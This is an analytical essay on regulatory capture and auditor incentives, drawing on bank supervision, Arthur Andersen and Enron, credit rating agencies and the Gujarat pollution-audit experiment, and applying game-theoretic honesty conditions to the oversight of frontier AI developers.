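The political scientist Marver Bernstein claimed in 1955 that regulatory agencies have a life cycle: they start out vigorous and end up protecting the industries they regulate. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as a result of repeated interaction between an agency and an interest group. In the model, how far regulation deteriorates depends on how patient the political authorities, the regulator and the firm are, and on what each of them knows. Governments set up the first bodies for testing frontier AI models in 2023, so on this account their conduct so far is weak evidence of how they will behave once their relationships with developers have matured.

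*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows how such bargains can survive even when officials are replaced often. In its basic model, each official serves for one period while the firm lasts indefinitely. The official may find evidence that a product is dangerous and can sometimes hide that evidence. The firm later offers a well-paid job to an official who was lenient. Unlike a bribe, the job is public, so the next official can see that leniency was rewarded. No one has to propose anything improper, and investigators have no secret agreement to uncover. The arrangement works only if the firm expects officials to make many more such decisions and is patient enough to keep rewarding leniency.

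De Chiara and Schwarz propose a conditional ban, which bars officials from joining the firm unless they reported evidence of danger. This usually does less harm than banning every official, because some can still take their expertise into industry. But it also bars officials who honestly found nothing. And if the firm can affect how dangerous its products are, it has a reason to invest less in safety, because officials would then find more dangers and it could hire more of them.

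### What counts as capture

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. People often trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his 1971 article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that regulation is acquired by an industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, companies offer politicians votes and money in return for valuable protection, such as rules that keep out competitors.

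The way industry pays for favourable treatment can change over time. According to Mahoney's *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* (2025), changes in how the US Congress was organised made it less able to supply rules that enforced industry cartels. Jobs after government service then became a more important form of payment.

An official who wants nothing from the industry can still depend on it for information. Companies pay for research and share the results, which saves the regulator work but lets the companies decide what gets studied. An AI developer that designs the tests, runs them and explains the results has this kind of influence even if every number it supplies is correct.

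In 2013, the law professor James Kwak described a third route, which he called cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people who they feel belong to their own group, who have higher status, or who are in their social networks. Officials swayed like this sincerely believe that leniency is right, so banning gifts or later jobs in the industry does little to prevent this influence. The small community of AI safety experts would be exposed to it even if none of them wanted a job at a developer.

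Closeness between regulators and industry also has benefits, since the repeated dealings that encourage honest reporting would not exist without some of it. Reiss (2014) objects that people presume a very close relationship is bad, and that this makes good policies harder to identify.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". Carpenter set out what anyone who alleges capture should show:

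- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it
- that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it

The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Many accusations against regulators rest only on evidence that a decision pleased an industry, but an overseer that approves a safe model also pleases the developer.

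### Bank supervisors who take turns

Strict and lenient regulators are hard to compare because companies that choose a lenient regulator may differ from the rest. American banking allows an unusually clean comparison because a 1994 law led federal and state supervisors to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

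In the published version of the bank study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The 2013 version covers examinations from 1996 to 2010 and gives these shares.

| Change in rating | Made by federal supervisors | Made by state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
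| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Because the schedule was fixed in advance, federal supervisors did not systematically arrive when banks were in trouble. The gap in ratings was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, although their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began adjusting their books before the federal examiners arrived, which would make the true difference in strictness larger than the measured one.

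Agarwal and colleagues rejected the explanation that state and federal supervisors were sensibly dividing the work, with one doing a quick check and the other a thorough examination. State supervisors partly reversed federal downgrades, which they would have no reason to do if they were only making a quick check. They were also most lenient, compared with federal supervisors, when the local economy was weak and banks most needed a thorough examination.

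States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government rescue money. Other differences between states could explain these correlations, but a larger gap between the two supervisors' ratings of a bank also predicted trouble at that bank.

The 2012 version of the study listed industry capture among the explanations for differences between states. The published version instead attributes the leniency to concern for local economic conditions and, to some extent, a lack of resources. It finds no support for explanations based on regulators' self-interest, including the hope of a bank job. By Carpenter's standard, this is not clearly capture, because the banks may have done nothing to cause the state supervisors' leniency.

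It fits the theory of renegotiation better. Downgrading a bank during a local recession might reduce jobs and lending in the state, so a state supervisor has the most to lose from punishing it just when punishment is most needed. An AI overseer could face the same problem if a national economy came to depend on a few developers, even if its staff were incorruptible.

### Examiners inside banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised some of the largest American banks, commissioned a review of its supervision. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led the review and reported in 2009. He found that supervisors deferred too much to banks, and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed up less forcefully on those they found. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks of their starting the job.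 Staff were also reluctant to disagree with their superiors.

The report relied on interviews, so it can't establish how much stricter examiners would have been if they had kept more distance from the bank. But it describes a weakness that Tirole's model leaves out. An examiner may find a problem and want to act, but colleagues who value good relations with the bank may talk the examiner out of it. For a developer, e depends on everyone who has to agree before the overseer imposes a penalty.

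Regulators who move to banks may not be getting rewarded for leniency. In 2014 Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, three of the four economists behind the bank study, traced the careers of American bank regulators through publicly available CVs. They found that moves between regulators and industry increased in both directions when enforcement was intense. If regulators earned bank jobs by being lenient, more of them should have left for industry when enforcement was weak. The economists judged the pattern inconsistent with a simple exchange of leniency for jobs. It fitted better with the idea that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when regulators enforce them strictly.

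That explanation is only partly reassuring, because officials who expect to sell their knowledge of the rules might prefer complicated ones. Evidence from other industries is also mixed. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 2018 study in which US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them, and other researchers later cited those patents less, a sign of lower quality. They also cite a 2020 study in which the more accurate credit analysts at Moody's, a rating agency, were more likely to be hired by the banks whose securities they rated. An overseer should therefore examine the decisions departing staff made before they left, because the number of departures alone is not very informative.

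### Industry influence on AI policy

In 2024 Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture US regulation. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues policymakers discuss, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and nine control of information. Seven thought companies' high status affected officials' views.

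These numbers measure how often experts raised a concern, not how often capture occurred. Because there were 17 interviews, the concerns are best read as a list of things to investigate.

Later events fit the experts' worries but don't confirm capture. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and submit to outside audits. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill. But the governor argued that it could give people false confidence by covering only the largest models, and Anthropic had said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anyone alleging capture would have to show that the bill served the public interest and that company pressure changed the governor's decision. In 2025 he signed a narrower law that required safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but no outside audits.

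The federal process is voluntary and gives officials few penalties to impose, so when they don't act, it can be hard to tell whether they have been captured or never had any power. The two problems need different remedies, since restricting officials' future jobs would not help an agency that lacks the authority to act.

### Users who watch the regulator

An overseer that loses something when people stop believing in it has a reason to enforce, even when the developer would prefer it didn't. In 2024 Zainab Alalawi and colleagues built a three-player game to study this. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Regulators benefit when people use AI, for example because taxes on AI products fund their budgets.

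*Do LLMs trust AI regulation* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses this game with specific payoffs. The regulator gains 4 if users adopt AI, and enforcing the rules lowers its payoff by 0.5. If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, and developers follow the rules, the regulator gets 4 by being lenient and 3.5 by being strict. If the regulator is lenient, developers can save 0.5 by breaking the rules without risking a penalty of 1.5.

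If users adopt AI only when the regulator has a reputation for strictness, a lenient regulator gets nothing, while a strict one still gets 3.5. Alalawi and colleagues found that such conditional trust can lead to effective regulation and safe development if enforcement doesn't cost too much. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a strict regulator gets −1, so it is again better off being lenient.

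Buscemi and colleagues then had language models play the three roles. In a single round with conditional trust, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o moved towards trust, strict regulation and safe development, but agents running on Mistral Large showed little trust. Across their experiments, they concluded that conditional trust could make cooperation worse. Because the two models, both released in 2024, gave such different results, the experiments are better evidence about those models than about how regulators behave.

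The more serious limitation is that users in the game know the regulator's reputation before they decide. Depositors could not have known how lenient the bank supervisors were, because American supervisors keep their bank ratings confidential. Hospitals and companies that buy AI systems could make adoption conditional on good oversight, but only if they could tell a strict overseer from one that merely claims to be strict.

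### Remedies and what they cost

An overseer can rotate its staff to shorten the relationships that collusion depends on. In the earlier example, collusion required a δ of at least 0.6. If an official has a 40% chance of moving to another company's file each period, a δ of 0.9 falls to 0.54, which is too low for the developer to promise a large enough favour.

But honest reporting also depends on the relationship. If only one official knows of the developer's good standing, the developer discounts its future value at the same δ of 0.54, far below the 0.83 that honesty required. The overseer can avoid this by keeping written records and making its promises as an institution, so that the developer keeps its good standing when a new official takes over. An unwritten exchange of silence for favours is harder to pass on, although De Chiara and Schwarz showed that visible job offers can do it.

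Rotation also wastes expertise. An examiner who needs six months to understand a company spends a quarter of the time learning if moved every two years, and a tenth if moved every five. In 2025, the legal scholar Peter Wills listed rotation at least every five years among the possible safeguards for supervising frontier AI. A much shorter interval would be hard to sustain because few people are qualified and models change quickly.

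Having two overseers take turns is a different measure, and the bank study suggests it may weaken enforcement. Before the 1994 law, banks faced both federal and state examiners in every cycle. Alternating between the two reduced banks' paperwork but made supervision more lenient overall, because the stricter supervisor was in charge only half the time.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that the conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate also help them collude, and that the usual remedies for collusion, such as rotating staff and limiting discretion, weaken cooperation too. They proposed keeping long relationships but adding a third party, such as an environmental group or a trade union. It would see everything the regulator sees, have a seat in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

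A third party that gains nothing from the relationship between a developer and its overseer has no reason to accept a fresh start that benefits only those two. Suppose an overseer on its own punishes 40% of the concealments it learns about, below the 56% needed to keep the developer honest. If a third party can force a penalty in one third of the remaining cases, the total rises to 60%, which is enough.

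The third party has to see confidential information, which in AI may include trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. Limiting access to a few people with security clearance reduces that danger, but a small permanent group can also grow close to the developer. Companies might capture the third party, or the third party might be so hostile that it challenges every reasonable compromise. A developer that expects a lawsuit after each honest report has more to gain from concealment, so the third party's right to object may need to cover only cases where the overseer has found a concealment and decided not to act.

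A less intrusive measure is to require the overseer to publish its reasons whenever it finds a breach and imposes no penalty. It could still forgive a developer that came forward voluntarily, or one whose failure looked like an honest mistake. Other developers would see what it had forgiven and why, so giving in to one would damage its credibility with the rest. Customers would also have some evidence of how strict it was.

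Publication can expose a flaw before the developer has fixed it, so some cases call for a delay. It can also embarrass developers that reported their own problems, and so discourage others from doing the same. Officials may respond with vague standard phrases, or avoid recording a breach at all so that they have nothing to explain. A rule that covered every investigation the overseer opened, including those that ended without a finding, would make this harder, but the overseer would then name some companies that had done nothing wrong.

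## What changes when the audited company chooses its auditor?

An outside auditor could be the independent third party that a developer and its regulator need, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market that worked otherwise. Such an auditor plays two repeated games at once, one with its client and one with the investors, regulators and members of the public who rely on its reports. The client can replace the auditor if it dislikes a report, and the others can stop believing the auditor if a report proves false. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* calls this a double reputation.

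### When honesty pays the auditor

Let L be the value of what an auditor keeps by being lenient. This includes the client's future fees and, for an evaluator of AI models, continued access to them. Let R be the value of everything the auditor would lose if its leniency came to light, and q the chance of that happening. Honesty pays the auditor if

L ≤ qR

If a client is worth 10 in future profits and the auditor's reputation is worth 60, the chance of exposure has to be at least one in six to deter the auditor from misreporting to keep the client.

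The condition assumes that exposure drives business away, but whether it does depends on what other clients want. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, asked 17 members of audit committees, the board members who supervise a company's audit, to choose between pairs of audit teams. A team's past accuracy explained their choices better than most other features did. Erinc's thesis also found that companies generally prefer auditors with better results in official inspections. But if most of an auditor's potential clients have something to hide, a reputation for leniency can bring in business, and R may be negative.

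An auditor's expertise cannot make up for an unwillingness to report what it finds. In a widely used definition, quoted in *Measuring Audit Quality* by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. An auditor that discovers 90% of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 45%. Discovering every breach would raise that only to 50%, while reporting every breach it discovers would raise it to 90%.

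### Why size might protect an auditor

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms are more independent than small ones. An auditor that already knows a client's books can profit from the next audit, and it loses that profit if the client dismisses it. But if it gives in to one client and the public finds out, it may lose the profits from all its other clients, and a large firm has more of those profits to lose.

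Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients, and one threatens to leave unless it gets an undeserved favourable report. If such a report has probability q of being exposed, and exposure would make the auditor lose all n clients, honesty is in its financial interest when n is at least 1/q. The auditor needs ten clients if the chance of exposure is 10%, and fifty if it is 2%. Very few companies build frontier AI models. For an evaluator with four of them as clients, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 25%, unless the evaluator also had a reputation to protect in other work.

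Having many clients does less to keep an auditor honest when many of them want leniency. Suppose an auditor has twenty clients and each false report has a 10% chance of being exposed. If one client demands leniency, the auditor is better off refusing. If seventeen do, it is better off giving in to all of them, because it would lose most of its business by refusing anyway.

The people who sign a report may also have much more at stake with one client than their firm does. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined 499 local offices of the five largest American audit firms. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the total sales of all the firm's clients, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the total in its local office. If dependence on fees made auditors lenient, the effect should have shown up in these offices.

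Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were stricter with clients that were large relative to the office auditing them. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, these clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive the coming year. Larger clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting themselves from lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which would be worse if a big client failed. In September 2000, Francis sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was considering a ban on selling consulting services to audit clients.

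### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of those five firms, with about 85,000 employees worldwide. In 2000 it earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. The $52 million was about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue. If Enron's business was as profitable as the rest, and exposure would destroy the firm, even a 1% chance of exposure should have been enough to keep Andersen honest.

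In February 2001 senior partners at Arthur Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained. That November Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients left, and Andersen stopped auditing American public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

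Andersen's reputation was therefore valuable and at risk, but that did not guarantee careful auditing. One explanation is that the firm's incentives differed from those of the partners handling the account. A partner who owes half of his income to one client, and would lose all of it if the firm collapsed, is financially better off being honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 50%. The partners may also have thought that exposure would bring only a small penalty. In June 2001 Andersen had settled SEC charges over its audits of another client, Waste Management, for $7 million. Some of the failure may also have been poor judgement, which the condition does not cover because it applies only to deliberate leniency.

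One case can't overturn Reynolds and Francis's finding about average behaviour. But auditors can behave well on average while the worst cases cause most of the harm, and a regulator that relies on auditors has to worry about those cases.

Andersen's collapse also made it harder to punish the next firm, because only four large audit firms remained. In 2005 the US government let one of them, KPMG, avoid a criminal trial over illegal tax shelters by paying $456 million and accepting supervision. The attorney general said convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and even the national economy. A government could find it similarly hard to punish an AI evaluator, because so few are able to examine frontier models.

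### Rating agencies and the search for a good grade

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. They also missed the danger at Enron and lost credibility when it collapsed, according to Marandola's *Credit Rating Agencies*. Unlike Andersen, they kept their business. By 2007 they had given their top grade, AAA, to many investments built from risky mortgages. One analyst had written in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Many of the AAA investments then failed.

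*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that earns its fee only if the company selling the bond decides to publish the rating. Sellers don't publish bad ratings, so the agency earns nothing by being honest about a bad bond. It inflates the rating if the fee exceeds the value of its reputation multiplied by the chance of being found out. That chance is the precision of the agency's analysis multiplied by the chance that a bad bond defaults. If the analysis is right 90% of the time and 20% of bad bonds default, the chance of being found out is 18%, and the agency's reputation must be worth at least 5.6 times the fee to keep it honest. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% of bad bonds default, it would have to be worth 22 times the fee. The model also assumes that some investors take ratings at face value, and inflating ratings is more profitable when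 there are more of these investors.

Bond sellers can benefit from shopping around even if every rating agency is honest. Suppose an honest agency mistakes a bad bond for a good one 10% of the time. If the agencies' mistakes are independent, a seller who takes a bad bond to three of them has a 27% chance of getting at least one good rating, and needs to publish only that one. Bolton and colleagues found that competition between two agencies can therefore serve investors worse than a monopoly, although two ratings could in principle give them more information. They cite evidence that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch, a third agency, became a stronger competitor.

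Paying rating agencies in advance, whatever they conclude, would remove their reason to inflate ratings, but sellers could still hide bad ones. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend requiring sellers to disclose every rating they obtain. They add that an agency paid in advance may put less work into its analysis, so someone would also have to supervise its methods. A similar rule could require AI developers to register each outside evaluation before it begins, so that the public would know if a report never appeared.

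Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked whether concern for reputation was enough to discipline an agency. They found that it was only when a large enough share of the agency's income came from work other than rating complex products. A simplified example shows why. An agency receives s each period from other work, and c whenever it gives a complex product a good rating. Half of these products deserve one, so an honest agency earns s + c/2 per period on average. If exposure would end all its business, and δ is 0.9, it gains nothing by inflating a rating as long as

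c ≤ 9q(s + c/2)

The agency needs to earn at least 55% of its honest income from other work if the chance of exposure is 10%, but only 10% if the chance is 20%. An evaluator that also works for banks or governments would therefore be safer to rely on than one that gets all its income from a few AI developers, if those other customers would leave after a scandal.

In Mathis and colleagues' model, when complex products are a major source of income, the agency sometimes inflates ratings, and always does so once its reputation is good enough. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which the agency builds trust with accurate ratings and then exploits it for fees, much like Sobel's adviser. Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the share of risky mortgage securities rated AAA had risen over the preceding eight years. This is consistent with their theory,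 but honest agencies that had become too optimistic about house prices could also have produced the rise.

Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, see regulators' reliance on ratings as a bigger problem than payment by sellers. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when sellers pay. But a pension fund that is legally required to hold highly rated bonds needs the ratings whether or not it believes them, so an agency loses little business when people stop trusting it. A law that required AI developers to obtain a certificate could weaken evaluators' incentive to be careful in the same way, unless the government also withdrew the licences of careless evaluators.

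### The Gujarat experiment

Mathis and colleagues proposed that sellers pay a central platform, which would choose and pay the rating agency. Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

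The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the existing system. The other half entered a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
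- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the existing system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but in the repeat readings 59% were above it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The next table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

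| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more violations in the reformed one, so the improvement came at least partly from incentives, not just from attracting more honest firms.

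Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

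The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports led plants to pollute less only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

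The reform improved every part of the auditor's honesty condition. Plants could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report, which lowered L. Repeat measurements raised q. If a college chose the readings to repeat independently, there was an 89% chance that it would repeat at least one of ten falsified readings. Auditors also had more to lose because they were paid more.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argued that each change would probably be weak alone. For example, an auditor that depends on clients for its next contract might still prefer a reputation for leniency even if someone checks its readings.

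The experiment ran for two years, so it is also unclear how well the results would last. The colleges might eventually have started colluding with auditors. An AI version would need an evaluator's findings to be repeatable. A second team can rerun a test on a stored copy of a model, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether the model would try to escape human control. Paying them to agree could lead them to copy each other.

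### Replacing the auditor every few years

Limiting how long an auditor can keep a client also reduces L. If a client is worth 1 per year and δ is 0.9, the future years of an open-ended relationship are worth 9. With three years left after the current one, they are worth about 2.4, and in the final year there is no future value left. A new auditor may also discover what its predecessor missed or hid, which raises q.

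But the company still chooses the next auditor, so auditors can still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's existing system barred an audit firm from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. Nobody measured what auditors would have done without the limit, so we can't tell whether it had any effect.

After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress instead required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit every five years. Congress's investigators reported in 2003 that most large audit firms expected a change of firm to raise the cost of the first year's audit by more than 20%. The European Union has required changes of firm since 2016, generally after ten years, with possible extensions.

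Italy has the longest experience with compulsory auditor rotation, which it introduced in 1975. In 2015 Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, and that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. In the United States, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent reporting was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and found no evidence that it became more likely in long relationships. Companies planning a fraud may be the ones that change auditors, so the American result does not prove that the auditors' inexperience with the client was the cause. Both studies still suggest that frequent rotation has real drawbacks.

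Duflo and colleagues suggest that their reform could use assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would also suit AI evaluators, who have to learn a developer's internal tools and security rules. A public body could assign an evaluator for several years and have a different one repeat a sample of its work. This would preserve expertise without letting the developer choose its evaluator.

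### Regulatory markets for AI

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a larger role for private overseers. Governments would set outcomes, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those outcomes. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write rules, monitor compliance and impose penalties. Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system might cover.

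They argue that governments can't turn goals into technical rules quickly enough, and that leaving the rules to industry lets private companies make decisions about public values. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper and better methods. For example, a bank's regulator might build software that continuously samples the bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. A regulator could also operate in many countries, with a licence from each.

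Companies would still choose among regulators and might choose the most lenient, as Countrywide did when it changed its bank regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing the private regulators and controlling their licences. In the honesty condition, the licence adds to R only if the government can tell when a regulator has failed. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their approach will not suit every situation.

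In 2025 California legislators considered a voluntary version, SB 813, which did not become law that year. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### Paying regulators when nothing goes wrong

How a government pays private regulators affects whether they look for faults. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment schemes. Under a bounty, a regulator earns money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company.

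In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. A thorough regulator pays 1 for them and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one pays nothing and catches nobody. AI companies compete to release a system first, and cutting corners makes them faster but risks a disaster. The companies see how thorough the regulator is before deciding how safe to be. With a government payment of 1.2, a regulator's payoffs are as follows.

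| What the companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under a bounty, a thorough regulator deters every company, so it catches none and loses its investment of 1, however large the bounty. Regulators therefore become lax and companies become unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, only a thorough regulator keeps the payment, so being thorough is worthwhile as long as the payment is greater than 1.

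Bova and colleagues simulated regulators and companies that gradually copy whichever strategies earn more. Vigilant incentives made thorough regulation much more common but not permanent. If companies always act safely, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2, so regulators relax and unsafe conduct can return. If companies never act safely, a payment of 1.2 is too small to get thorough regulation started. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8, because a thorough regulator keeps it only if it catches both competing companies, and it has a 36% chance of doing so.

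In the model, larger payments keep regulators at work even where the risk is low and society would gain more from faster development. Private regulators had less of this problem than a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate. The government regulator deterred more unsafe conduct, but it also slowed companies down when there was little reason to. This comparison assumes that a government regulator always works at full strength, whatever the level of risk.

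The model also assumes that the government finds out whenever a regulator misses an unsafe company. If the government finds out only with probability u, a lax regulator keeps, on average, a share 1 − u of its payment, and the payment has to exceed 1/u to make thoroughness worthwhile. A payment of 1.2 is enough only if the government discovers more than 83% of missed cases. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies, so the scheme reduces but doesn't remove the need for public verification.

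Bova and colleagues' model matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. In a real market, they expect companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably, but they leave collusion and capture to later research. Vigilant incentives could counter this pressure to be lenient only if the government payment that regulators risked losing were worth more to them than what they could earn by pleasing companies. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove much of the pressure, but also some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hope will improve regulators' methods.

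All three researchers later contributed to the model by Alalawi and colleagues, in which users' trust replaces the government's payment. Neither model has had a field test comparable to the one in Gujarat.

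## What happens when one side expects the relationship to end?

A developer benefits from honest reporting only while it has future trust to lose, and this incentive can disappear in several ways. Both sides may know when their dealings will stop, or only that they could stop at any time. A developer may see a gain so large that it would give up the overseer's trust to get it. It may also expect to move beyond the overseer's reach, where losing trust has no consequences. Economists call the resulting loss of cooperation an end-game effect.

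### Working backwards from the last period

Suppose an oversight programme closes on a date that everyone knows, and nothing replaces it. As before, g = 10, q = 0.5, v = 4 and δ = 0.9, and the overseer is certain to stop relying on the developer if it discovers a concealment. With N periods left after the current one, a developer that conceals a finding expects to lose

q(δv + δ²v + … + δᴺv) = 18(1 − 0.9ᴺ)

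| Periods left after this one | Expected loss from concealment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 15.8 |
| No end | 18 |

The developer gains 10 by concealing an unwelcome finding, so the threat deters it only while at least eight more periods remain. In each of the last eight periods, the developer does better by concealing.

The overseer can do the same calculation. It has no reason to rely on reports in those eight periods, so it will impose precautions then, whatever the developer did earlier. The developer then has no trust to lose in the ninth period from the end, so it conceals there too. The same reasoning applies to the tenth period from the end, and so on back to the first. This method of working out the last move first, called backward induction, predicts that honest reporting never starts, even in a relationship of a thousand periods.

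### A small chance of meeting someone committed

The unravelling requires each side to be certain that the other calculates this way. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a small doubt can delay it. In their game, two players, here called Ann and Bob, each get 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets a (more than 1), and the partner gets b (less than 0). Ann thinks there is a small chance that Bob always plays "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move.

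If Bob is a calculating player, cheating Ann while she cooperates would reveal this, and both would then cheat to the end. If he cooperates, she remains unsure whether he is calculating or playing tit for tat. Ann risks little by cooperating until Bob first cheats, because he can exploit her for at most one round. If he plays tit for tat, she earns 1 in almost every remaining round. With enough rounds left, even a small chance that he does so makes cooperation worthwhile for her.

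Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on the size of Ann's doubt but not on the length of the game. If a is 1.5, b is −1 and Ann thinks there is a 1% chance that Bob plays tit for tat, a calculating Bob is certain to imitate that strategy while more than 702 rounds remain. The real limit may be much lower. Kreps and colleagues note that when Bob is certain to play tit for tat, their formula allows for cheating in the last ten rounds, but Ann would cheat only in the last one.

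Similar reasoning gives a more exact answer for the reporting game. Suppose again that the overseer sees a 1% chance that the developer is committed, and that it learns of any concealment immediately. A strategic developer conceals in the last period, so the overseer relies on the developer's reports then only if it sees at least a 50% chance that the developer is committed. One period earlier, a 25% chance is enough, because a strategic developer will often disclose to protect its reputation. The required chance halves with each earlier period and drops below 1% in the seventh period from the end. If δ is at least one half, a strategic developer therefore discloses everything until the last seven periods, however long the relationship. The effect would be weaker if q were low, because concealment would take longer to come to light.

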